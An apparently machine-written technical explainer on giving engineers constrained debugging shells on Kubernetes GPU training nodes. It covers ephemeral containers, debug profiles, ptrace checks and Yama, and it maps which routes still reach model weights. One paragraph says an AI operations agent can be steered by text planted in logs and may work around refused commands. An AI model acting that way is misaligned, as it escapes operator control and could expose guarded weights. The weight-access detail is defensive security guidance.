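# Constrained debugging environments on production accelerator nodes

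## What runs on a production accelerator node, and why would anyone need a shell there?

A constrained debugging environment lets a person or a program inspect software running in production, but with fewer permissions than debugging normally gives them. It is usually a shell, an interactive session in which the user types commands and the machine runs them. Operators decide beforehand what the shell cannot do, such as read another program's memory or write to certain disks. These environments matter particularly to AI developers because much of the software they need to inspect is a large model in training or in service, and the server that runs it also holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

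The weights are worth guarding because they are the result of all the expensive work that goes into a model. The research organisation RAND (2024) focused on them for that reason in a report on AI security, citing reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both earlier-generation models. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs but still needs hardware to run the model and a description of its architecture, though RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

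### One node of a large job

Large models train on many servers at once, sometimes thousands. Each is a production accelerator node, which is a server running a real job on GPUs (chips that do arithmetic in bulk) or similar hardware. Many organisations manage such fleets with Kubernetes, an open-source system that decides which machine runs which program and replaces programs that fail.

The lowest software layer on a node is the host kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It controls the hardware, and every other program on the machine must send it requests, known as system calls, to open a file, send data or start another program. The GPU driver, which lets programs use the accelerators, is also installed on the host. NVIDIA, which makes many of these chips, requires its driver on the host, but not its CUDA Toolkit, the software developers use to write GPU programs. So every container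 that uses an NVIDIA GPU on the node depends on the same host driver.

The container runtime, which starts and stops containers, comes next. A container packs a program together with the files it needs and keeps it separate from other programs. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, which its documentation page *Pods* defines as one or more containers that share storage and network resources and always run together on the same machine. The containers in a pod share one IP address and can reach each other's network ports as though they were a single computer. Most pods hold one container. On an accelerator node, that container runs the trainer process, the program that computes with the weights for training or serving, and there is often one such process per GPU.

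GPUs have to be added to a container explicitly. In the set-up that NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes, a low-level tool called runC creates the container and, before starting it, calls a small NVIDIA program called the hook. The hook reads the container's configuration and passes instructions to another tool, including which GPU devices to inject. This happens separately for each container, so a debugging container may run in the same pod as the trainer process and have no access to the trainer's GPUs.

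The node also uses storage, most of which is outside the node itself. Training jobs save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the training state, so that they can resume after a failure. They usually save them to shared storage that all the nodes can reach. The pod's specification lists this storage as a volume, and Kubernetes mounts it as a directory inside the container.

### Containers as processes

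*From Linux Primitives to Kubernetes Security Contexts*, a guide from the training company LearnKube, describes a container on Kubernetes as "just a regular Linux process". Ordinary containers on a node run directly on the host's kernel and share it, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel.

The kernel keeps containers apart mainly with namespaces. According to *namespaces(7)* in the Linux manual, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own isolated copy. Linux has eight types, which cover process IDs, mounts, networking, user IDs, hostnames and a few other things, but none covers GPUs. A companion feature, control groups, limits how much memory and processor time a set of processes may use. Access to a GPU depends on which device files the container has and on its control group's device rules.

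*Linux containers in 500 lines of code*, a programmer's tutorial from the Linux 4.7 era, builds a small container from these parts. Its program creates a process with six new namespaces. The new process sets its hostname, switches to its own directory tree, enters a user namespace if the kernel supports one, gives up a list of privileges, blocks some system calls, and then runs the user's program. The order matters because a process can't rearrange mounts after giving up the privilege to do so. In the resulting shell, whoami prints "root", but on the host the same process runs as user 10000. Production runtimes do much more, but they use the same kernel features.

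Whether a shell can touch the trainer process therefore comes down to what the kernel records about each of them. A user ID is the number that says on whose behalf a process runs. *credentials(7)* distinguishes the real user ID, which determines who owns the process, from the effective one, which the kernel consults when the process asks for a shared resource such as shared memory. (For files Linux consults a further ID, which normally matches the effective one.)

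Root is user ID 0. On a traditional Unix system, a process with that effective ID bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided this power into capabilities, which an administrator can grant or withhold individually. DAC_OVERRIDE lets a process ignore file permissions, and SYS_PTRACE lets it trace other processes and read their memory. SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations, from mounting filesystems to administering device drivers, that *capabilities(7)*, the manual page that lists all the capabilities, suggests the nickname "the new root".

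A process can thus have user ID 0 and lack most of root's power, but user ID 0 still carries some risk. *Linux containers in 500 lines of code* points out that even after dropping its capabilities, root can write to parts of /proc, the directory through which the kernel exposes running processes and some of its own settings. Assessing what a shell can do therefore requires checking both its user ID and its capabilities.

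Two kinds of namespace matter most for debugging. A process (PID) namespace determines which other processes a process can see and signal. According to *pid_namespaces(7)*, a process can see those in its own namespace and in any namespace nested inside it, but not those in the parent. A shell on the host can therefore see the trainer process, but a shell in another container cannot unless it is configured to share the trainer's process namespace or use the host's. Processes in different mount namespaces see distinct directory trees, according to *mount_namespaces(7)*, so a checkpoint directory can be present in the trainer's container and missing from another container on the same node.

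### Where the weights sit

A job cannot compute with weights that stay in secure storage, so running it puts copies on and around the node. There are five places to look for these copies.

- GPU memory holds the weights that the chips are computing with. In a large job the trainer processes often split the model among many GPUs, so one node may have only a slice of it.
- Host memory, the server's ordinary RAM, holds weights on their way between storage and the GPUs. Some jobs also keep part of the model there for longer, because GPU memory is scarce.
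- Shared memory is a region of host memory that several processes can use at once. Some training and serving systems put weights there to hand them from one process to another, or to make a restart quicker. Kubernetes allows the containers of a pod to communicate through shared memory, so this copy may be within reach of a container other than the trainer's.
- Mounted checkpoints look like ordinary files. A checkpoint directory commonly has the slices from all the nodes in it, which makes it a more complete copy than anything in one node's memory.
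- Remote storage needs no mount at all. If the pod holds a key or token for a storage service, a process that can use that credential can request checkpoints over the network. A broadly drawn credential may open the checkpoints of other models too.

An operator who protects only the trainer process's memory has dealt with a minority of these. RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might get closer to a model's weights, and two of them closely match the end of the list above: additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, and the exploitation of exposed credentials. The same report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with access control and monitoring, because many other protections depend on this. That is harder with production nodes, since every node that joins the job is another system that holds weights.

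RAND also observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights, and proposes that authorised people work with them only through software interfaces that make copying difficult. A general-purpose shell is nearly the opposite. Yet engineers who open one rarely want the weights. They usually want to find out which function the program is stuck in, or which machine has stopped responding. Linux permissions don't separate this kind of debugging from access to the weights. SYS_PTRACE, for instance, allows both debugger tracing and copying another process's memory.

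### Why anyone wants live access

Logs and metrics are enough to diagnose many faults, but hangs are harder. In synchronous training, the common form, each GPU computes its share of a step and then exchanges results with the others before any of them can continue. If one process stalls, the rest wait for it, and soon every chip in the job is idle. There may be no error message because nothing has crashed, and the cost of the idle hardware grows with the size of the job. Kubernetes has begun to support such tightly coupled programs with an alpha feature in version 1.35, off by default, that links pods into a group so that the scheduler can place them together.

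Restarting a stuck job from its last checkpoint often gets it going again, but it also discards the stuck processes' memory, their open connections, and the point each had reached in its code. The fault may then recur a week later. An operator can have a watchdog program save some of this evidence before each restart, which is a good reason not to open a shell every time, but the watchdog only works for faults that somebody foresaw.

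Kubernetes can add a debugging container to a running pod. *Ephemeral Containers*, the documentation for this feature, explains that it is sometimes necessary to inspect an existing pod to troubleshoot a bug that is hard to reproduce. The feature's design proposal, *KEP-277* (2019), gives examples with invented users. Jonas, who works in operations, has a pod that suddenly cannot connect to an internal service. He inspects it without restarting it and finds that the cluster's name service isn't responding. Thurston cannot reproduce a fault with the debug build of his program, so he attaches a debugger to a pod that is showing the fault. Both run web-style services, where losing one pod hardly matters. In a synchronous training job, restarting one pod commonly interrupts all the others, so there is a stronger case for inspecting a pod before restarting it, and more pressure to do so quickly.

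Debugging is also difficult in practice because many production images, the packaged files from which containers start, contain no debugging tools, and some have no shell. Engineers leave these out on purpose. According to the Kubernetes project, minimal images give attackers less to work with, use fewer resources and deploy faster. Whoever investigates a fault therefore has to bring the tools, and may not have built the program. According to the proposal, support staff want to attach a known-good debugging environment to a pod whose contents they did not choose.

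### Who holds the shell

The person with shell access is usually an authorised engineer. Most of these engineers only want to fix the job, but even a careful one can leak data by accident, for example by attaching a memory dump to a bug report, and a few may mean harm. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND's report defines five levels of security, and its threat model includes insiders from the third level up.

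Someone with stolen credentials may have the same shell as the engineer. The kernel can't distinguish between them because it checks user IDs and capabilities, not intent. RAND treats insiders and attackers who pose as them together to some extent, because measures that reduce the risk from one also reduce the risk from the other. Unlike the engineer, the thief goes straight for the weights and cares little whether the job keeps running.

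The shell's user may also be an AI agent doing operations work, a program in which a language model chooses commands, runs them and reads the results. An agent can work in many sessions at once and much faster than a person. It reads logs and error messages, so an attacker who can write text into them may be able to steer it. It may also treat a refused command as an obstacle to its task and try to get around it, even if nobody told it to access the weights. With a human engineer, a company can rely on training, contracts and the risk of getting caught. These do much less to restrain an agent, so security depends more on what the shell technically allows.

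For any of these holders, a constrained shell raises two questions: which diagnoses of a malfunctioning job still work once the operator has taken powers away, and whether the shell can still reach the weights in any of the five places where they are kept. Neither answer is much use alone. An operator could protect the weights by preventing the shell from seeing the trainer process or its files, but then the holder could not use it to diagnose most hangs.

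## How does Kubernetes put a debugger into a running pod?

Kubernetes gives engineers five ways to open a session near a live trainer process. They can run a command in the trainer's own container, add an ephemeral container to the running pod, start an altered copy of the pod, start a new pod with a view of the whole node, or use a debug sidecar, a helper container that has been in the pod from the start. All five go through kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line client, but they differ in what the session can reach by default.

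| Way in | Image | User ID | Namespaces | Volumes | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kubectl exec | The trainer's | The trainer container's | The trainer container's | All that the trainer has | The trainer's variables and tokens |
| Ephemeral container | The engineer's choice | The debug image's, unless the pod sets one | The pod's network and shared memory; the trainer's processes on request | None by default | None by default |
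| Pod copy | The original's, a replacement, or an added one | As in the original pod, unless the engineer changes the image | Those of a new pod | The original's | The original's service account and variables |
| Node debug pod | The engineer's choice | The debug image's, often root | Usually the host's | Usually the node's whole disk | Whatever is on that disk |
| Debug sidecar | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance | The pod's; processes only if the pod shares them | Those that the team declares | Usually the pod's service account token |

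A service account is the identity that a pod uses towards the cluster.

### Running a command in the trainer's container

With kubectl exec, an engineer starts a new process in a running container. The process has the trainer's user ID, files, environment variables and GPUs, and kubectl has no option to request more. It also has only the trainer's tools, so the engineer can't open a shell if the image doesn't include one. *Debugging Running Pods on Kubernetes* (Merlevede, 2023) adds that exec is less useful where teams follow the common advice not to run containers as root.

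An exec session is a poor debugger, but it can usually reach the model weights. A trainer container usually has the checkpoint directory mounted and a storage credential available, and the session can use both without any extra capability. An operator who forbids debugging containers but allows exec therefore leaves the more direct route to the weights open.

Exec is safer on a container that doesn't hold the model. For example, NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages GPU drivers on a cluster, keeps a driver container running. Engineers following NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide run a command in that container to read the log of Fabric Manager, the service that controls the switches between GPUs. They can investigate the switches this way without entering the trainer's pod.

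### Adding an ephemeral container

An ephemeral container brings its own tools. Kubernetes introduced the feature as an alpha in version 1.16, moved it to beta in 1.23 and declared it stable in 1.25. The command that most people use to create one, kubectl debug, became stable later, in 1.30. The design proposal for the command, Kubernetes' *KEP-1441* (2019), and the earlier one for the containers themselves describe the process between them:

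1. kubectl fetches the pod's description from the API server, the central service that handles changes to the cluster.
2. It adds an entry to the pod's list of ephemeral containers, giving an image, a command and a security context (the settings for user ID, capabilities and similar privileges). It writes the result to a separate address for this purpose, the pod's ephemeralcontainers subresource.
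3. The API server discards every change in the request except those to that list.
4. It then validates the entry, and refuses it if it has a forbidden field or the name of an existing container. Admission controllers, components that can alter or reject a request, receive the whole pod to inspect.
5. The kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on the node, notices the change and starts the container with the same code it uses for ordinary ones.
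6. The kubelet publishes the container's status, and kubectl, which has been watching for it, connects the engineer's terminal.

The trainer process keeps running throughout. Kubernetes has a separate address for adding a debugger because administrators asked for close control over who can add one. The default admin and edit roles don't include this permission.

Unless the pod's containers share a process namespace, the debugger can see only its own processes. To see another container's processes, the engineer names that container as the target, and the container runtime places the debugger in its process namespace. Sharing processes across the whole pod instead lets all its containers see each other's processes, and the operator must enable it when creating the pod. EnterpriseDB's *Debugging processes across container boundaries on Kubernetes* (2025) describes targeting, together with a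 suitable profile, as a much simpler replacement for older workarounds that launched separate pods.

Targeting works only if the container runtime supports it. According to Kubernetes' *Debug Running Pods*, without that support the debugger may fail to start, or may start in isolation and show none of the trainer's processes. Even when targeting works, the two containers have separate filesystems, though a debugger with enough privilege can reach the trainer's files through /proc.

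### What nobody can undo or reserve

Nobody can change or remove an ephemeral container once it is in the pod, and Kubernetes will not restart one that has exited. An engineer who needs a second session has to add a second container under another name. During the alpha period, users asked for a way to remove these containers, because restarting a pod to get rid of a debugger is disruptive. Others wanted admission controllers to evaluate a pod by everything ever added to it, which they can't do if entries disappear. The Kubernetes documentation, last edited in August 2026, still rules out removal.

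The main danger is a forgotten shell. A dropped connection doesn't close it, and the API has no call to kill it, so somebody has to exit the shell or send its process a signal. Until then, according to the Kubernetes design proposal, other people can attach to the container or run exec in it. Because permission to use exec covers every container in a pod, someone who isn't allowed to create a debugging container could use the privileges of one that a colleague left open. A training pod may run for weeks, and the shell could stay open that long. Starting the shell under a time limit prevents this.

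The record of a session is less durable than the entry. *The session that left no record* (2026), an article from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, reports that the API stops showing a session's exit code and duration after later updates to the pod. The article also lists the target container's name among the lost details. That looks like a mistake, since the name is part of the entry, which nobody can remove.

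Ephemeral containers cannot reserve processor time or memory, so the debugger has to use what the pod has to spare. The original proposal ruled out such reservations, and the August 2026 documentation still does, on the grounds that a pod's resource allocations are immutable. According to the Kubernetes API reference, the kubelet may evict the pod if the debugger pushes the pod over its allocation. An engineer who loads a large set of debugging symbols into a trainer pod with little spare memory could therefore end the training job.

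The same rule normally prevents the debugger from accessing the GPUs. Kubernetes usually assigns GPUs based on the number requested in a container's resources field, which an ephemeral container may not set, so the runtime creates no GPU device files for it. According to *Container NVIDIA GPU*, a container with four GPUs has seven of these files, one for each GPU and three for the driver. An engineer in an ordinary ephemeral container can therefore examine the trainer's processes on the CPU but can't query the GPUs.

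Operators should check for two exceptions that can give a debugging container access to GPUs. A privileged container has every capability and gets the host's device files, including those for the GPUs. Some configurations of NVIDIA's container runtime inject GPUs into any container whose environment variables request them, and whoever creates a debugging container can set its variables. Operators can configure the runtime to ignore such requests from unprivileged containers.

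### Copying the pod

kubectl debug can also leave the original pod alone and create a second one from its description. The engineer may swap in a debug build, replace the program's command with a shell, or add a container of tools. Processes are visible across the copy by default. Most profiles also strip its labels and health checks, so that it receives no production traffic and Kubernetes doesn't kill it for failing a check. This works well for a program that crashes at startup.

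Copying the pod works badly for debugging a hang because the copy, like a restarted job, starts without the state of the stuck processes. If the fault depended on that state, or on one bad chip, it may never recur in the copy. A copied trainer may also wait for the rest of the job, which isn't set up to include it.

The copy repeats the original pod's request for GPUs, and if the cluster can't meet that request, the copy stays in the Pending state and never starts. This is more likely if the engineer asks for the same node, because the job is probably using all of that node's GPUs. The engineer can have kubectl delete the original pod to make room, but that also ends the stuck process. The copy also has the original's volumes, so a trainer that starts in it could write into the live job's checkpoint directory. It is therefore wise to change the copy's command first.

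### A pod with a view of the node

When an engineer runs kubectl debug against a node, kubectl creates a new pod and assigns it directly to that node. The pod requests no GPUs, so it doesn't have to wait for free ones. By default, it joins the host's process, network and inter-process communication namespaces and mounts the node's root filesystem at /host.

*Debug Running Pods* notes that the debugging pod isn't privileged, so reading some process information may fail. But many debug images run as root, and container runtimes normally give root default capabilities that include DAC_OVERRIDE. Such a session can still see every process on the node and read most of its disk, including other pods' files.

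In the post *kubernetes debug profiles* (2025), a container security specialist describes trying to start a container from a node shell by calling containerd, a widely used runtime, directly. Under the older default profile, the attempt failed because the kernel refused a mount that the new container needed. It succeeded under the sysadmin profile, which grants full privilege. A container started this way bypasses Kubernetes' admission controllers, so they can't block it.

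Diagnosing some node faults no longer requires this much access. Node Log Query, which reads a node's logs through the Kubernetes API, became stable in version 1.36. According to PerfectScale's *Kubernetes 1.36 Release*, engineers previously needed a remote login or a privileged debug pod to diagnose node-level problems.

### Debugging profiles

A debugging profile is a named set of privileges that kubectl debug applies to the container it creates. Kubernetes added profiles because users wanted more control over these privileges, and a separate flag for each setting would have made the command tedious to use. The table follows KEP-1441 and, for the legacy profile and the details of the restricted profile, an older version of kubectl's source code (Kubernetes, 2022).

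| Profile | On an ephemeral container | On a node |
|---|---|---|
| legacy | Adds nothing | Host namespaces; node's disk at /host |
| general | Adds SYS_PTRACE | Host namespaces; node's disk at /host; no added capabilities |
| baseline | Adds nothing | Isolated namespaces; no host disk |
| restricted | Requires a non-root user; drops all capabilities; blocks privilege escalation; applies the runtime's default system-call filter | The same restrictions, with isolated namespaces and no host disk |
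| netadmin | Adds NET_ADMIN and NET_RAW | Adds the same two, with host namespaces |
| sysadmin | Privileged | Privileged, with host namespaces and the node's disk at /host |

"Adds nothing" still leaves the container with the runtime's default capabilities. The restricted profile is the only one that takes those away.

The profile names can also be misleading. In the older source code, netadmin made a node container fully privileged, although KEP-1441 lists only two network capabilities for it. An operator can check which privileges a session received by reading the security context of the container that Kubernetes created.

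A debugging tool may need both root and the right capabilities. *kubectl debug netadmin profile*, by the engineer who added that profile in version 1.27, begins with a firewall tool that printed the error "you must be root". The user was already root, but the container lacked the NET_ADMIN capability. Conversely, if the pod sets a non-root user for all its containers, some capabilities from a profile may have no effect, because Linux normally drops them when a non-root process starts a program.

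A pod's settings can prevent a debug container from starting even under sysadmin, the most powerful profile. *K8s* (2024), a blog post on custom profiles, describes a debug image that ran as root and would not start under sysadmin because a setting required a non-root user. The post attributes that setting to the profile, but in KEP-1441 sysadmin sets only the privileged flag, so the container more likely inherited the requirement from the pod.

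### The new default and custom profiles

KEP-1441 planned to keep legacy as the default through version 1.35, switch to general in 1.36, and remove legacy in 1.39. The default did change in 1.36, which was released on 22 April 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026). Kubernetes' *kubectl debug* reference page for 1.35 gives legacy as the default, while the 1.36 version of the page gives general and no longer lists legacy as an option. *Debug Running Pods* still names legacy as the default, but it was last edited in February, before the release. Legacy will not be completely removed until after 1.38, which is due on 16 December 2026 according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 29, 2026* (2026).

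The new default profile, `general`, adds the SYS_PTRACE capability to an ephemeral container, whereas the old default, `legacy`, adds nothing. Clusters that enforce the baseline security standard forbid SYS_PTRACE, so a plain `kubectl debug` command that worked there with an older client may now fail. For node debugging, the two profiles are nearly the same.

The default profile depends on the kubectl version, because profiles exist only in kubectl. Two engineers with different kubectl versions can run the same command on the same pod and get different privileges. Both defaults are probably still in use, because Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 22, 2026* (2026) lists new patch releases for 1.35 as well as for 1.36 and 1.37. *kubectl debug and ephemeral containers* recommends that scripts name the profile they need.

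Teams that find the built-in profiles too rigid can write their own. A custom profile is a file that specifies part of a container's configuration, such as environment variables, volume mounts or capabilities. The feature reached beta in version 1.31 (Kubernetes, 2024) and became stable in 1.32. kubectl first applies a built-in profile and then merges the file over it, so the file's settings override any that conflict (Kubernetes, *KEP-4292*). The file can't change the container's name, image or command, or any setting that belongs to the pod as a whole.

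The merge can accidentally remove privileges. An example in *Debug Running Pods* combines the `general` profile with a file that adds NET_ADMIN and SYS_TIME. The file's capability list replaces the profile's, so the container gets those two capabilities but loses SYS_PTRACE. A team that wants all three has to list them in the file.

An engineer can just as easily add privileges with a custom profile or a different built-in one. kubectl applies both kinds of profile on the engineer's computer before it contacts the cluster. Profiles are therefore a convenience, and they don't limit what an engineer can do unless an admission rule on the cluster rejects containers that exceed the permitted privileges.

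### A permanent sidecar or a container on demand

The team declares a debug sidecar in the pod's description, and Kubernetes starts it along with the trainer, so nobody has to create it during an incident. Since version 1.29, Kubernetes has by default supported a dedicated type of sidecar container that starts before the main program and keeps running for the pod's lifetime.

A debugging sidecar is ready immediately, which is very useful when a fault lasts two minutes or the node's network is too broken to download a debug image. Security staff can also review the sidecar's image, user ID, capabilities and mounts before the job begins. Unlike an ephemeral container, the sidecar can reserve memory and processor time, which lowers the risk that a debugging tool gets the trainer evicted. It could also reserve a GPU, but Kubernetes normally assigns each GPU to one container, so the trainer would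 lose that GPU.

The drawback of a sidecar is that it has its privileges all the time, in every pod of the job. To let it inspect the trainer, the operator usually has to turn on process sharing for the whole pod. If the sidecar also has SYS_PTRACE, a thousand-pod job contains a thousand containers that could inspect a trainer, and on most days nobody needs any of them. Anyone with exec permission on those pods, or who exploits a flaw in the sidecar's software, gets that access too.

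An on-demand container avoids this exposure until somebody creates it. But the permission to create one is permanent, and without an admission rule, anyone who has it can choose any image and the sysadmin profile. An engineer under pressure to restart an expensive job is also likely to ask for more privilege than the fault requires.

A general-purpose shell is better created on demand, provided that the cluster fixes the image and privileges beforehand and the session has a time limit. The sidecar makes more sense for a fixed, recurring task, such as recording what each trainer process is doing when a job stalls. A program that does only this needs no shell, and reviewers can check everything it can return.

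## What does a debugger lose without SYS_PTRACE and SYS_ADMIN?

Without SYS_PTRACE, a debugger cannot override the kernel's rules about which processes it may inspect. Its system calls still work wherever those rules allow an ordinary user to make them, as they often do on an accelerator node. A shell with the trainer's user ID can usually browse the trainer's files without any capability, and on some nodes it can also copy the trainer's memory. Losing SYS_ADMIN affects the inspection of a single process less than it affects changes to the machine around it, such as mounting a disk.

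The kernel's ptrace access check can allow a debug container's shell to read the trainer's memory even after an operator removes SYS_PTRACE. The same check can return "permission denied" on the trainer's files to an engineer who is root in another debug container.

### The ptrace access check

Linux runs this check when one process, the caller, tries to inspect or control another, the target. The name comes from ptrace, the system call that debuggers use, but many other interfaces depend on the same check. According to Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, it goes as follows:

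1. If the caller and the target are threads of the same process, the kernel allows access immediately.
2. Otherwise the kernel chooses which of the caller's IDs to compare. Depending on the interface, it uses either the real user and group IDs or the ones that Linux consults for files.
3. The kernel refuses access unless the caller's user ID equals the target's real, effective and saved user IDs, and the caller's group ID equals all three of the target's group IDs. A caller with SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace is exempt.
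4. It refuses access if the target is not "dumpable", again unless the caller has SYS_PTRACE there.
5. It compares capabilities. The caller must be in the target's user namespace and have every capability in the target's permitted set, which is the set of capabilities the target may use. SYS_PTRACE exempts the caller from this too.
6. It consults any other security modules that the operator has enabled, such as Yama or SELinux, and each of them can refuse.

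If no check in this sequence denies access, the caller gets it. SYS_PTRACE exempts a caller from the tests of IDs, dumpability and capabilities, but a caller that passes those tests doesn't need it. Removing the capability from a shell that would pass them anyway therefore has no effect. An operator who also wants to block the system call needs a seccomp profile, which filters calls by name.

Matching IDs are common on training clusters because many training and debug images run as root. If both containers also have only the runtime's default capabilities, the debugger passes the capability comparison too. This can happen under kubectl's legacy profile.

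A mismatch in group IDs is easy to overlook. If a pod's settings specify a user ID but no group ID, the container runtime looks up the group in each image's list of users and uses group 0 if the user isn't listed. A trainer and a debugger can then have the same user ID but different group IDs, in which case the kernel refuses the debugger access to the trainer.

The user namespace condition matters because Kubernetes doesn't give pods their own user namespaces by default. Containers then share the host's user namespace, so SYS_PTRACE in a debug container would apply to every process on the node. In practice, the container's process namespace limits the capability to processes inside that namespace, except in a node debug pod that joins the host's process namespace.

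#### Dumpability

The dumpable flag originally determined whether the kernel could write a core dump, a file containing a crashed process's memory. Most processes are dumpable. The kernel normally clears the flag for a process that has changed its user ID or started with extra privilege, and a process can also clear its own. According to *Yama* in the Linux kernel documentation, ssh-agent, which holds a user's login keys, clears its flag to stop other programs from attaching to it.

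A trainer could protect itself in the same way, by clearing its dumpable flag. A shell with the same user ID would then need SYS_PTRACE to read its memory or open its files through /proc. The trainer would have to clear the flag after it starts, rather than rely on its launcher to do so, because Linux normally makes a process dumpable again when it runs a new program. The team would also lose core dumps, which are sometimes the only evidence left after a crash.

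#### A capability the debugger lacks

The comparison of capabilities can cause a confusing refusal on nodes with fast networks. IPC_LOCK lets a process lock memory so that the kernel can't swap it to disk, and operators often grant it to training jobs whose network cards read and write host memory directly. Suppose a trainer runs as root with IPC_LOCK, and a debug container runs as root with only the default capabilities, which don't include it. The kernel refuses the debugger access even though their IDs match, because the trainer has a capability the debugger lacks.

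The usual remedy is to give the debugger SYS_PTRACE. A narrower one is to give it IPC_LOCK instead, which lets it pass the comparison without being able to inspect other users' processes, though the debugger would still have to satisfy Yama.

### Read mode and attach mode

Before version 2.6.27, Linux had a single kind of ptrace access check. It now has a read mode, for operations the kernel developers consider less dangerous, and an attach mode, for operations that can change or control the target. The table shows which mode applies to each interface, where PID is the target's process number.

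| Interface | What the caller gets | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching with ptrace | Control of the target, including its memory and processor registers | Attach |
| process_vm_readv | A copy of part of the target's memory | Attach |
| /proc/PID/mem | The target's memory in the form of a file | Attach |
| pidfd_getfd | A working duplicate of one of the target's open files or connections | Attach |
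| /proc/PID/root | The target's directory tree, including its mounted volumes | Read |
| /proc/PID/environ | The environment variables that the target started with | Read |
| /proc/PID/fd | Links to the target's open files | Read |
| /proc/PID/maps | A list of the target's memory regions, without their contents | Read |

A process that passes the read-mode check can open the trainer's mounted volumes and read its environment variables, where operators sometimes put storage credentials. For someone who wants the weights, this access may be more useful than a copy of the trainer's memory.

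The attach-mode requirement for process_vm_readv is also odd, since the call can only read. In *mm,procfs*, a 2025 kernel change, Nakryiko remarks that read mode seems more reasonable for it but leaves the rule alone. If a later change switched the call to read mode, anyone relying on Yama to protect a trainer's memory would lose that protection against process_vm_readv, because Yama restricts only attach mode.

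Opening /proc/PID/mem or /proc/PID/environ requires passing ordinary file permission checks as well as the ptrace access check. The file permissions allow access only to the file's owner, normally the target's user, and to callers with a capability such as DAC_OVERRIDE. A non-root process with SYS_PTRACE and a different user ID may therefore fail to open /proc/PID/mem, even though it could read the same memory with process_vm_readv.

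Opening a link in /proc/PID/fd reopens the target's file, so the kernel checks the caller's own permission for that file. This method doesn't work for network connections. pidfd_getfd duplicates a descriptor the target already has open, so it also works for network connections. *CVE-2026-46333* (2026), a security advisory from Qualys, confirms that this call requires attach mode.

According to the Linux man-pages, a caller who fails the access check for /proc/PID/stat gets a filtered version of the file instead of an error, and the kernel writes no audit record. An engineer could mistake the filtered values for real ones. An "operation not permitted" error on attaching may mean only that another debugger is already attached, because a process can have only one tracer at a time. The TracerPid line in /proc/PID/status gives the existing tracer's process ID and is worth checking before asking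 for more privilege.

Attaching a debugger can also make some of the target's system calls return early with an error, and a program that doesn't expect the error may misbehave. The manual lists this as a known bug.

### Yama

Yama is a small security module that makes attaching harder. Linux kernel documentation explains its purpose with a desktop example: an attacker who takes over a chat program could attach to the same user's browser or SSH session and extract credentials from it. Yama narrows the old rule that processes of one user may inspect each other. Its ptrace_scope setting has four values:

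- At 0, Yama adds no restriction.
- At 1, the default, the caller must have SYS_PTRACE or a particular relationship to the target. Normally the target has to be a descendant of the caller, such as a program that the debugger itself started.
- At 2, the caller must have SYS_PTRACE.
- At 3, no process may attach, even with SYS_PTRACE.

These values affect every interface that uses attach mode, so they apply to memory copying as well as debugging. They also affect programs that ask their parent to trace them, which is how a debugger normally starts a program. The request works at 0 and 1, requires SYS_PTRACE at 2 and fails at 3.

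Yama does not restrict ptrace's read mode at any of its four settings. An operator who sets Yama to 3 blocks the usual ways of copying the trainer's memory, but could easily miss that a shell with the trainer's user ID can still open /proc/PID/root and read the trainer's checkpoint directory.

#### Exceptions at value 1

Neither a shell in a debug container nor one opened with kubectl exec is an ancestor of the trainer. When ptrace_scope is 1, Yama therefore stops both from attaching unless they have SYS_PTRACE or the trainer has allowed it. A process can allow one debugger at a time, and the permission extends to that debugger's descendants. Crash handlers in Firefox and Chromium use this feature.

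It suits a debug sidecar, which could give the trainer its process number at start-up. An ephemeral container doesn't exist until somebody needs it, so the trainer can't name it in advance. The trainer can instead allow any process that passes the other tests, including processes in other process namespaces, but that leaves the trainer, the process that most needs protection, as exposed as it would be at 0.

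According to the Linux man-pages, a program that sandboxes itself with a user namespace can also accidentally weaken Yama's protection. The user who creates the namespace has, from the parent namespace, every capability over the processes inside it. That includes SYS_PTRACE, which is all Yama requires when ptrace_scope is 1 or 2.

#### Changing the setting on a live node

All pods on a node share one value of ptrace_scope, so an operator who lowers it to debug one trainer lowers it for every other process on the machine. Changing it requires SYS_PTRACE, and in ordinary containers the part of /proc that holds it is mounted read-only.

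According to Qualys, lowering the value again requires a reboot. The kernel's documentation applies this restriction only to 3, and a reader's comment under the Qualys advisory describes lowering the value from 2 to 1 on Ubuntu. The kernel's documentation is the better guide here. A setting of 3 is also a poor choice for a node that may need live debugging, since the reboot would end the stuck process the engineer wanted to examine.

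Qualys warns that setting ptrace_scope to 2 prevents non-root users from attaching the debugger gdb or the system-call tracer strace to a running process, and that it may break some container debugging and tools that save and restore processes. Qualys also lists the profiler perf, but that is doubtful because Linux normally uses a read-mode access check to decide whether perf may profile another process, and ptrace_scope doesn't affect read-mode checks.

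### A hole in the dumpable test

In May 2026, Qualys published a flaw that had been in Linux's check since November 2016. It affected programs that start with root's privileges and then switch back to the user's own ID. Such a program passes the comparison of IDs, so only the dumpable flag protects whatever it opened while privileged. The kernel kept that flag with the record of the process's memory. When the program exited, the kernel discarded this record slightly before it closed the open files, and in that interval it skipped the dumpable test.

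An ordinary user could use the interval to take over the program's open files or connections with pidfd_getfd. Qualys built four working exploits for default installations of Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora. Two disclosed password hashes and the machine's SSH keys. The other two ran commands as root, so a user whose shell had no capabilities could gain all of them on an affected host.

Setting Yama's `ptrace_scope` to 1 did not help, because the attacker had started the privileged program and so was its parent. At 2, the attacker would have needed SYS_PTRACE, so Qualys recommended that value to anyone who couldn't patch immediately. Three of the four exploits also relied on programs that gain privilege when a user starts them. The restricted debugging profile blocks this, so those three would probably have failed in a container using it.

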